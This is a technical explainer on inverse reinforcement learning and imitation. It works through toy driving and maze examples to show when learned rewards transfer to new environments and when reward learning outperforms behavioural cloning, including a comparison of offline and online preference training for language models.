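A car can be in the left or right lane. At each step, the driver steers left or right, which puts the car in that lane for the next step. The driver gets a reward of 1 for each step in the right lane. In this example, γ = 0.9 and β = 1.

The driver has the same options for the next step in both lanes, so being in the right lane is worth exactly 1 more than being in the left. Steering right therefore has a Q-value 0.9 higher than steering left, and the driver steers right 71% of the time in either lane.

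With two states, two numbers remain free. One is a constant added to every reward, and the other is c, the difference between the values of the two lanes. Apart from the constant, every reward that fits the driver's behaviour gives c for each step in the right lane and 0.9 · (1 − c) for steering right.

Now suppose a mechanic reverses the steering, so that steering left takes the car to the right lane. The table shows how often a learner trained on each reward heads for the right lane.

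| c | Reward for being in the right lane | Reward for steering right | Original steering | Crossed steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 71% | 50% |
| 1 (the driver's own) | 1 | 0 | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 2 | −0.9 | 71% | 94% |

The reward in the first row is log π plus a constant. Its soft value is the same in every state regardless of the transitions, so a learner trained on it acts exactly like a cloned policy in any environment. A method can therefore recover a valid reward that transfers no better than cloning.

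### What a penalty on the reward adds

A penalty picks one reward from this set. Among the rewards that fit the driver perfectly, a tiny squared penalty that weights all four state-action pairs equally picks the one with c ≈ 0.45. A learner trained on that reward heads for the right lane 48% of the time after the change.

The driving log does not favour 0.45 over 1. Every value of c gives the log the same likelihood, so the odds between any two values are the same after seeing the data as before. If the selected reward transfers, it is because the penalty happened to encode a correct assumption about the driver.

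### Watching the expert somewhere else

Watching the same driver in the car with crossed steering would show which reward the driver has, since the driver would still head for the right lane 71% of the time only if c = 1. A change in how much the driver cares about the future would also distinguish the rewards. If γ fell to 0.5, a driver with the lane reward would steer right 62% of the time, while a driver rewarded for steering right would still do so 71% of the time.

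Cao and colleagues prove in general that two discount factors, or two sufficiently different sets of transitions, can determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when this fails. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second make the same non-constant change to the reward, neither expert's behaviour can reveal it.

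*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Rolland and colleagues, turns this into a test for two experts who share a reward but act in different environments. The test uses a matrix whose columns contain the possible shaping terms of both environments. With n states, the matrix has 2n columns, and the reward is determined up to a constant if the rank is 2n − 1. This is the highest possible rank, because constants count as shaping in both environments.

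### When the environments are too similar

The rank test assumes we know both experts' policies exactly. Suppose the second car's steering sends it to the wrong lane 1% of the time, instead of being crossed. Two drivers are still enough to pass the test. But in this car, a driver with the lane reward would steer right 70.7% of the time, and one with the reward for steering right would do so 71.1% of the time. Telling the two rewards apart reliably would take about 60,000 recorded choices, compared with about five in the car with crossed steering.

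Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make this objection with their own two-state example, in which the true reward is 1 in the second state and 0 in the first. Actions have no effect on the next state in one environment and almost none in the other. The two environments pass the rank test, but the expert in each is also nearly optimal under the exact opposite of the true reward. In a third environment, an agent in the second state can choose to stay there. The agent stays 66% of the time under the true reward and 36% under the reversed reward.

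They therefore define transfer with a margin of error. A learned reward is ε-transferable to a set of environments if the policy it produces in each one loses at most ε under the expert's true reward. They replace the rank test with principal angles, which measure how far apart the two environments' sets of shaping terms point in the space of all rewards. With constants left out, the angle is 0.6° between the original car and the slightly faulty one, and 84° between the original and the crossed one.

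They prove that a reward transfers to any transitions if it makes two or more experts in sufficiently different environments nearly optimal. They also prove that a reward recovered from a single expert transfers to small changes in the transitions. In the lane example, even the reward for steering right is off by only 0.4 percentage points when the steering becomes slightly faulty.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

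A second environment isn't always available, so another approach is to restrict the reward. If the reward can't depend on the action, only c = 1 fits the driver. AIRL uses this restriction to learn what its inventors call a disentangled reward, one that produces the right policy whatever the transitions. It gives the function f in its discriminator the form

f(s,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g should become the reward and h should absorb the shaping. As shown earlier, f equals log π_E once the learner matches the expert. If the true reward is r(s) and transitions are deterministic, log π_E(a|s) is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same form. The question is whether g must then equal r.

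Subtracting one expression from the other gives u(s) + v(s′) = 0 for every possible transition, where v is γ(h − V) and u is (g − h) − (r − V). If two states can both follow s, v must be the same in both. When a chain of such pairs links all the states, v is constant everywhere, so g equals r plus a constant. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the paper that introduced AIRL, calls this linking requirement the decomposability condition. It also proves a converse, that a reward disentangled from all possible transitions must depend only on the state.

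Fu, Luo and Levine tested the claim by using learned rewards to train new policies for a maze whose wall had moved and for a four-legged robot with two legs disabled. The state-only rewards worked in both cases, although the robot did worse than with the true reward. Rewards that could also depend on the action did not transfer.

Ni and colleagues make the same claim for f-IRL and describe the decomposability condition as mild, but the condition can fail in simple environments. For example, suppose a robot on a chessboard must move one square up, down, left or right at every step. It alternates between black and white squares, so no black square shares a predecessor with a white one. Adding 1 to the reward of every black square then leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged. If a new environment lets the robot stay where it is, a learner trained on the altered reward may settle on a black square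 even if the true reward gives it no reason to.

Random transitions cause a different problem. Suppose one action always takes a car to the middle lane, while the other takes it to the left or right lane with equal probability. All three lanes are linked, so the decomposability condition holds. But adding 1 to the right lane's reward and subtracting 1 from the left lane's changes neither action's expected return, so the expert behaves as before. This change in reward matters once a car can choose the right lane directly.

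Kang therefore lists four requirements for AIRL's result: a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, linked states that the data cover, and training that reaches an exact match. If any one of them is missing, the guarantee fails. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also finds cases where the decomposability condition holds but AIRL can't recover the reward. It proposes a rank condition on the transition matrix instead and argues that real environments usually satisfy it.

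Restricting the reward to states also assumes that the expert's reward doesn't depend on the action, but many real costs, such as fuel, do. If the driver's true reward had c = 0.5, so that part of it came from steering right, a state-only method would still return c = 1. After the steering was crossed, it would predict that the driver heads for the right lane 71% of the time, when the true figure would be 50%.

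### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists more often assume that they know the reward for one action, the anchor, in each state. In John Rust's model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost is set in the model rather than estimated from the data.

Setting the anchor's reward to zero, with β = 1, turns the identification formula into an equation for V alone:

V(s) = γ · E[V(s′) | anchor] − log π(anchor|s).

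It has exactly one solution, which determines the reward of every other action. This needs neither a state-only reward nor deterministic transitions.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent, which is true as long as the environment stays the same. In the lane example, setting the reward for steering left to zero in both lanes makes V equal in both, so c = 0 and the learned reward is the one for steering right. This reward reproduces the driver's behaviour perfectly until the steering changes. For the reward to transfer, the anchor must be a fact about the expert, such as a known price.

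*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) takes the normalisation as given and studies the errors that arise after it. The obvious procedure estimates the reward from the expert's environment and then uses it to solve the new environment. Any error left from fitting the first environment's equations then passes directly into the second problem. The paper's coupled procedure solves both sets of equations together as a single minimax problem. This adds a correction to the second set that cancels the leftover error to first order, leaving only effects of roughly the square of that error. The correction doesn't remove errors from estimating the first environment's transitions.

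They tested this in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, using 2,500 expert episodes and 25,000 episodes from the altered environment. At the lowest temperature tested, the squared error in the new environment's state values fell from 83.4 to 6.7. The policy's shortfall from the best policy fell much less, from 0.171 to 0.168. Both procedures used "no treatment" as the anchor, so the comparison doesn't test whether that anchor is right.

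### Choosing where to watch

If a second environment helps, the learner can choose which one to use. In active inverse reinforcement learning, the learner decides what the expert demonstrates next. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose from a fixed list of environments. This makes sense when the environment is easy to change and the expert's time is expensive, as with a driving simulator with adjustable road conditions.

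Their algorithm first cycles through the list to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how strongly each environment's best policy would respond to changes in the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations haven't determined, and picks the environment where that response is strongest. In the lane example, changing c has no effect on behaviour with the original steering. Raising c by 1 changes the log of the driver's odds by 0.018 with the slightly faulty steering and by 1.8 with the crossed steering, so the algorithm would choose the crossed steering.

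The main test used lists of ten random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 demonstrations, each method was tested on 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst loss among them, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. The first column covers lists whose environments all differed from one another to a similar degree, and the second covers lists where some environments were near-duplicates and others were unusual.

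| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no initial cycle | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after an initial cycle | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier method for designing environments | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Taking each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

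The rewards learned in a single environment transferred slightly worse than the cloned policies. The gain in transfer came from seeing the expert in several environments, not from having a reward. Actively choosing the environments helped mainly when the list contained many near-duplicates, because taking them in turn then wasted demonstrations.

In a second test with 100 small mazes, active choice without the initial cycle did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn after 100. It often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert who wanders at random in such a maze shows that no reachable square is worth more than another.

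Villin and colleagues' guarantee requires the initial cycle, even though the algorithm did better without it. For new environments, the guarantee also includes an error that more demonstrations can't reduce, because some features of the reward may not affect behaviour in any environment on the list. The tests covered only small environments where the researchers could compute policies exactly.

Other people can be part of the environment too. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it. The follower's choices reveal only its average reward against that strategy. Suppose a ranger patrols the north and south of a park equally often. One poacher gets 1 in the north when the ranger is away and -1 when the ranger is there. Another gets 0 there either way, and both get 0 in the south. Both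 average 0 in the north, so they each go there half the time. If the ranger then stays in the south, the first goes north 73% of the time at temperature 1, and the second still goes half the time.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, a leader that keeps to one fixed strategy cannot find a nearly optimal strategy, however much data it collects. Their remedy is again active, with the leader varying its strategy to draw out the responses that would reveal most about the follower's reward.

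### When the model of the expert is wrong

All these results assume that the expert is soft-optimal, usually with a known temperature and discount factor. People don't fit these assumptions exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and Villin and colleagues, extend their guarantees to imperfect experts by adding an error term that depends on how far the expert is from optimal.

That term is reassuring only if the environments differ enough. The original car and the one that goes to the wrong lane 1% of the time are too similar. If the driver steers right 71.5% of the time in the second car instead of the predicted 70.7%, the two observations together imply c = −1.1, which would wrongly suggest that the driver dislikes the right lane. In the car with crossed steering, an error of a whole percentage point would only move c from 1 to about 1.03.

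An analyst who assumes the wrong discount factor can infer the wrong reward even for the original car. Suppose a driver with γ = 0.9 steers left and right equally often, but the analyst assumes γ = 0.99. A reward of 100 for being in the right lane and −99 for steering right then seems to explain the driver's behaviour perfectly, since 0.99 · 100 − 99 = 0. But with this reward and the true discount factor, steering right would be 9 units worse than steering left, so the driver would almost never do it.

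*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, proves that the standard models of experts aren't robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that even very mild errors in the assumed model can lead to very large errors in the recovered reward.

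The guarantees of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour don't contradict this, because they limit the size of the reward. If all rewards in the last example had to lie between −1 and 1, the worst reward the analyst could accept would make the driver steer right about 48% of the time instead of 50%. So limiting the size of the reward can reduce the damage from a wrong model of the expert, even though it can't show which reward is true.

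### What other kinds of data leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) compares the ambiguity that each type of data leaves in the reward with the ambiguity that each use of the reward can tolerate.

The lane example shows how the data types differ. Suppose the reward is c for each step in the right lane plus b for steering right, with true values c = 1 and b = 0. In the table, judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, and rewards that differ only by an added constant count as the same.

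| Data | What the data determine |
|---|---|
| The best action in each lane, without entropy | b + 0.9c is positive |
| How often the driver takes each action | b + 0.9c = 0.9 |
| Rankings of endless drives that start in the same lane | b + 0.9c = 0.9 |
| Rankings of single steps | b = 0 and c = 1 |
| The driver's choices with both kinds of steering | b = 0 and c = 1 |

Ranking endless drives that share a starting state reveals no more about the reward than the driver's own choices do, because the shaping terms cancel except for one that depends only on that state. In a short clip, a term for the final state also remains, so comparing clips with different starts and ends reveals the shaping too. T-REX trains on short clips but doesn't get this benefit, because it gives each clip the rank of the whole run it came from.

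Any of these data sets is enough to find the best policy for the original car. Predicting the driver's exact mix of choices in that car requires the second row or better, and predicting what happens with crossed steering requires one of the last two rows.

Comparisons between two language-model answers to the same prompt, as in DPO, don't determine any term in the reward that depends only on the prompt. Such a term doesn't change which answer to a prompt scores highest, but it can give an answer to one prompt a higher score than a better answer to another.

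## When learning a reward beats copying actions

A learner that stays in the expert's environment doesn't need the expert's true reward, so the case for reward learning there depends on whether it imitates the expert better than cloning does. The traditional argument is that it does so on long tasks. Ross and Bagnell showed that the loss from cloning can grow with the square of the number of steps T. The loss of a learner that closely matches the expert's occupancy grows only in proportion to T.

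### One mistake on a mountain road

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses a task in which one wrong action can leave the agent at the bottom of a cliff until the run ends. Suppose a car drives along a cliff for T steps, and each step at the bottom adds 1 to the loss. The expert never goes over the edge. The learner goes over at the first step with probability p and otherwise drives exactly like the expert.

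Cloning compares the learner's actions with the expert's only in the states the expert visited. The learner errs in one of those T states with probability p, so its average error rate is p/T, but its expected loss is pT. Occupancy matching compares where the learner and the expert spend their time. The learner spends a share p of its time at the bottom and the expert spends none, so the measured difference is p. The table shows the worst outcome if each method stops at an error of 0.001.

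| Steps | Cloning: chance of going over | Cloning: expected loss | Matching: chance of going over | Matching: expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 200 | 20% | 40 | 0.1% | 0.2 |

Swamy and colleagues prove the general versions. Matching the expert's rewards to within ε per step limits the loss to order εT. Matching Q-values on the expert's data alone limits it only to order εT², because a Q-value includes the later consequences of an action and can be as large as T. No algorithm can improve either rate in the worst case. Their own offline algorithm, which resembles ValueDICE, matches Q-values on the expert's data. Learning a reward or Q-function from demonstrations alone therefore doesn't remove the quadratic penalty, because the learner also has to observe the consequences of its own actions.

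But an error of 0.001 isn't equally easy to reach in both cases. Occupancy matching requires practice in the environment and an estimate of the expert's occupancy from a limited log. Swamy and colleagues themselves call reward matching the harder problem. A fair comparison must include the number of demonstrations each method needs.

### When cloning avoids the quadratic penalty

In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that maximum-likelihood cloning can do much better than the older bound suggests. This method minimises the log loss, −log π(a|s). The sum of that loss over a run is minus the log of the probability that the learner would make all the expert's choices, so a small total means the learner rarely departs from the expert at any point in the run.

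A simplified version of the argument assumes that the expert's policy is one of M candidates, all of them deterministic. If a candidate would depart from the expert somewhere in a fraction p of drives, it agrees with all N recorded drives with probability (1 − p)^N, which is at most exp(−pN). With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that agrees with the whole log therefore satisfies

p ≤ log(M/δ)/N.

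This limit doesn't contain T. A departure adds at most T to the loss, so the expected loss is at most T · log(M/δ)/N. With a million candidates, 1,000 recorded drives and 99% confidence, p is at most 1.8%. The expected loss is then at most 1.8 for a drive of 100 steps and 3.7 for a drive of 200.

The older bound is still correct, but it holds the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer, whereas the newer one holds the number of complete demonstrations fixed. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, which can lower the error rate. In the first driving example, doubling the length of the drive raised the number of wrong steps from 4.9 to 18.8. If the longer demonstrations halve the error rate, the number rises only to 9.7.

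The number of candidate policies also matters. If the driver can choose any of M rules separately at each of the T steps, there are M^T possible policies. The logarithm of that number is T · log M, which brings back the factor T².

| | Quadratic bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed as T grows | Error rate per step, ε | Number of complete demonstrations, N |
| Policy class | No limit on its size | Contains the expert, and its complexity doesn't grow with T |
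| Training loss | Any that achieves the error rate | Log loss |
| Expert | Learner disagrees with probability ε | Deterministic |
| Expected loss | At most T²ε | Order T · log(M)/N |

Transitions can be random in both cases, and neither bound requires practice in the environment.

The same counting argument shows when a reward can help. In a maze with 100 squares and four possible moves in each, there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies. With 1,000 demonstrations and 99% confidence, the formula limits the chance of a departure to 14%. Now suppose the learner knows the maze and knows that the expert is heading for one particular square by a standard shortest route. Knowing the layout and the form of the reward leaves only 100 policies, one for each goal, and the limit falls to 0.9%.

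### Limits when every state is separate

Without such knowledge, each state needs its own examples. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studies tasks with S states, where the expert's rule can change from step to step. A learner that copies the expert wherever it can has an expected loss of at most order S · T² · log(N)/N, even if the expert acts at random.

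They also prove that no method can guarantee a gap in expected reward between learner and expert smaller than order S · T²/N. This holds even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can practise for N episodes and ask the expert what to do in each state it reaches. DAgger's advantage therefore depends on a favourable task, such as one where the expert can recover from a mistake with little loss of reward.

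Knowing the transition probabilities does improve the guarantee. Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm for deterministic experts whose loss is at most of the order of the smaller of

T · √(S/N) and S · T^1.5/N.

For a problem with 10 states and 100 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, 500 demonstrations give a bound on the loss of 200 if the transitions are unknown and 14 if they are known. The bound of 200 is useless because the largest possible loss is 100. With 10,000 demonstrations, the bound falls to 10 for unknown transitions and 1 for known transitions.

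*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) proves that T^1.5/N is the best possible dependence on T and N with three or more states, even if the learner knows the transitions. But the proof allows experts who aren't optimal for the true reward. If the expert is optimal, an efficient algorithm reduces the loss to order 1/N in any task with three states and a reward only at the end. Inverse reinforcement learning is based on this assumption of an optimal expert, which cloning doesn't use.

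### The price of practising

A learner that doesn't know the transitions has to learn about them by acting. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives a lower bound for environments that d features describe linearly. To get within ε of the expert's return, a learner can need on the order of

d/((1 − γ)²ε²)

interactions, even if it already knows the expert's average features exactly. Halving the permitted loss quadruples the practice required. More demonstrations can't remove this cost for a learner that uses them only to estimate those averages.

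Demonstrations that also show the expert's actions can replace some online episodes. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) proves a lower bound on how much of each is needed. In its hard example, the required number of online episodes contains the factor exp(−N)/ε², where N is the number of demonstrations and ε is the allowed error, so the requirement falls quickly as demonstrations are added. Online episodes are most useful when demonstrations are few compared with the complexity of the set of possible environments.

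These are worst-case results, but they fit GAIL's need for 25 million state-action pairs per robot. Much of the data is needed to find good states by trial and error. A simulator that can start runs from demonstrated states reduces the amount needed, but a physical robot can't always start from those states.

### Experts who vary their actions

Cloning's loss can fall as 1/N when the expert is deterministic. Foster, Block and Misra found that with a stochastic expert and a general class of policies, the loss falls as 1/√N in the worst case.

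In the two-action problem, suppose A is worth 1, B is worth 0, and the expert chooses A 80% of the time. The share of A in a log of N choices is typically off by 0.4/√N, or 0.04 for 100 choices, so a clone that copies the share in a 100-choice log typically earns about 0.04 more or less per choice than the expert. These errors average to zero over many possible logs, which is how Rajaraman and colleagues can prove a rate close to 1/N for the *expected* loss, but someone with only one log is left with the error in that log.

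Learning a reward doesn't remove this uncertainty, because a maximum-entropy model fitted to the same log also reproduces the recorded share. It can help if a few reward weights determine choices in many states, because the learner can then pool evidence across those states.

### How curvature gives a faster rate

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) measure imitation by the KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's. For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, they prove that min-max inverse reinforcement learning with entropy reduces the excess divergence at the rate 1/N, compared with 1/√N in earlier guarantees.

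The improvement comes from the shape of the min-max loss. In the two-action problem with reward w for A and 0 for B, the loss is

log(1 + exp w) − w · (recorded share of A).

The recorded choices affect only the last term of the loss, which is linear in w, so sampling noise changes the slope of the loss but not its curvature. At the best weight, log 4, the curvature is 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.16. With 100 choices, an error of 0.04 in the recorded share moves the fitted weight by about 0.04/0.16 = 0.25. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance from the best weight, so the excess loss is ½ · 0.16 · 0.25² = 0.005. With 10,000 choices, the error in the share is ten times smaller and the excess loss is a hundred times smaller.

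Without entropy, the loss would be piecewise linear. If one piece sloped only slightly, a little noise could reverse its slope and move the fitted reward from one end of the piece to the other. In the worst case, the excess loss would then be proportional to the noise, which scales as 1/√N.

The KL divergence equals this excess loss when the temperature is 1. It falls a hundredfold, but the error in how often the learner chooses A falls only tenfold, from 0.04 to 0.004. The divergence can therefore shrink at a 1/N rate while lost return shrinks at a 1/√N rate.

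Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result holds even if no permitted reward explains the expert, but it then applies to how much the learner's divergence from the expert exceeds that of the best permitted reward. If A and B had to have the same reward, for example, the learner would stay at 50/50, and its divergence from the 80/20 expert would be 0.19 however long the log was.

The theorem also assumes that the transitions are known and that N is large enough for the curvature argument to apply near the best weights. If transitions are deterministic and some permitted reward explains the expert, the typical divergence approaches d/(2N). Cloning has the same d/N rate when d features describe the expert's *policy* in log-linear form. The better method is therefore the one that can describe the expert accurately with fewer parameters. For Pittsburgh's taxi drivers, 22 reward weights covered the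 whole road network, while a table of actions would need an entry for each combination of road segment and destination.

### Penalising both the reward and the policy

*Provable Benefits of Regularization* extends the fast rate to a learner that must learn the transitions by interacting with the environment. Its algorithm penalises the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy, with weight τ, and puts a squared penalty like LS-IQ's on the reward, with weight α. After K online episodes and N demonstrations, the remaining gap in the penalised problem is of order 1/K + 1/N, ignoring logarithms and the complexity of the function classes. This bound holds even if the expert's policy is stochastic.

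The squared penalty adds curvature to the reward's side of the problem on both expert and learner data, and the KL penalty adds it to the policy's side. Suppose a learner should choose A 80% of the time but underestimates A's value by 0.1. Under an entropy penalty of weight 1, it still chooses A 78% of the time and loses only about 0.0008 in reward plus entropy. Halving the error quarters that loss. A learner without the penalty might switch entirely to the wrong action and lose as much reward as the size of the error.

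The algorithm explores by adding a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has little data on. Because errors in value have a squared effect on regret, total regret grows only logarithmically with K in favourable function classes.

The table gives some of the rates that *Provable Benefits of Regularization* compares, leaving out all factors except the target error ε.

| Method | Expert | What the guarantee limits | Demonstrations | Online episodes |
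|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, separate states | Any | Expected loss of return | 1/ε | 0 |
| Log-loss cloning | Deterministic | Loss of return | 1/ε | 0 |
| Log-loss cloning | Any | Loss of return | 1/ε² | 0 |
| Min-max inverse reinforcement learning, linear rewards | Any | Excess trajectory KL | 1/ε | 0, with known transitions |
| Adversarial imitation, general function classes | Any | Loss of return | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
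| Adversarial imitation with both penalties | Any | Gap in the penalised problem | 1/ε | 1/ε |

The learner can perform worse than the expert despite the result in the last row. In the two-action problem with α = τ = 1, a uniform reference and equal weight on expert and learner data, the penalised solution chooses A about 66% of the time, and the gap in the penalised problem is zero. But if A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, the learner earns 0.14 less than the expert.

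Reducing τ to 0.1 brings the learner up to 78%, but it also makes the term in the bound that scales as 1/(τK) ten times larger. Since this bias is roughly proportional to τ for small τ, getting within ε of the expert requires a τ of about ε, and the 1/(τK) term then requires about 1/ε² episodes. The fast rate is therefore lost once the penalty is weak enough not to matter, which agrees with the lower bounds for the problem without penalties.

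### Judging and generating

Training a language model on a learned reward often beats fitting the policy directly to the same data, even though the traditional argument for learning a reward doesn't fit language models well. A model that can only append tokens can't practise recovering from a mistake, and the reward model is often as large as the policy.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) first shows why it is surprising that learning a reward can beat fitting a policy directly. Suppose the possible rewards are exactly the sums of log-probabilities that the possible policies produce. As shown earlier, each policy is soft-optimal for its own log-probabilities, so reinforcement learning on the fitted reward only recovers the policy that direct fitting would have found. Scoring new samples with the reward model adds no information about people's preferences,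 because the model learned them from the original data.

The experiments used Pythia models and a dataset of human preferences between summaries. The offline method trained a policy on the recorded pairs with DPO. The online method used the same pairs to train a reward model, which started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy. The policy then generated 25 summaries for each prompt and was trained with DPO on the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. The two methods differed only in the pairs used for DPO.

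GPT-4o rated the online method's summaries higher. A further round of online training, with no new human judgements, also improved a policy already trained on the recorded pairs. The online method's win rate stayed roughly 10 to 12 percentage points above that of offline training as the amount of preference data varied.

Swamy and colleagues tested several possible explanations:

- *More training.* A second pass over the recorded pairs didn't close the gap.
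- *More samples.* Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped.
- *More varied data for the reward model.* Online training still improved the policy when all the preference data came from one model.
- *A better penalty for departing from the reference.* Both methods used the same penalty. Adding a reverse-KL penalty to DPO had also failed to close the whole gap in earlier studies.

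Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. If training favours simple reward functions, the first stage learns a simple one. The second stage then searches only the policies that are optimal for simple reward functions, much as the known maze left only 100 policies. DPO's implicit reward doesn't narrow the search in this way because it behaves like a Q-function, so it has to encode which token to choose next as well as how good the finished summary is.

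Two observations support the idea that a simple reward model is enough. Ordinary reward models predicted held-out preferences better than rewards built from a policy's token probabilities. When choosing among sampled summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

The explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than generating. When summaries were only two words long, which leaves little to plan, online training improved the win rate by at most about 1 point. In another test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human reference. Online training gave no improvement there, because judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference and so is no easier than writing it out.

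These results have other possible explanations. The two-word task also replaced human preferences with GPT-4o's, and very short summaries may leave less to improve. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the human references, so it may have scored summaries inaccurately. Inaccurate scores would make online training fail whether or not generating a summary was as hard as judging one.

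The theory also predicts that the advantage vanishes with unlimited data, but the advantage didn't shrink over the range tested. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the dataset was too small to determine the best policy everywhere. That is plausible, but if so, the experiment couldn't test the prediction. They claim only to have found less evidence against their explanation than against the others. They also acknowledge that the Bradley–Terry model is doubtful for pooled judgements, since people who disagree can produce preferences that no single reward explains.

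### Conditions that favour each method

| Condition | Favours cloning | Favours learning a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Practice is impossible, slow or dangerous | A simulator or a known environment makes practice cheap |
| Coverage | Demonstrations include the states the learner will reach, or mistakes are easy to correct | Demonstrations are few, and one mistake leads to unfamiliar states |
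| Capacity | A simple policy describes the expert | A simple reward describes the expert, but the best policy is complicated |
| Expert randomness | The expert nearly always acts the same way in the same state | The expert varies, and a few known features explain the variation |
| Prior knowledge | Little is known about what the expert values | The form of the reward is known, and the expert is close to optimal for it |

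A task can meet some conditions that favour learning a reward and others that favour copying actions. For example, a surgical robot might have few demonstrations and a simple goal, but no safe way to practise. An offline reward method could still use what its designers know about the goal, but it couldn't learn what happens after the robot's own mistakes.

Cloning and reward learning can also work in sequence. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* allows the reference policy to come from cloning. The learner then starts from the cloned policy and is penalised for departing from it while training on the learned reward. A strong penalty preserves the clone's mistakes as well as its good behaviour, so the penalty's weight should depend on how much of the task the demonstrations cover.
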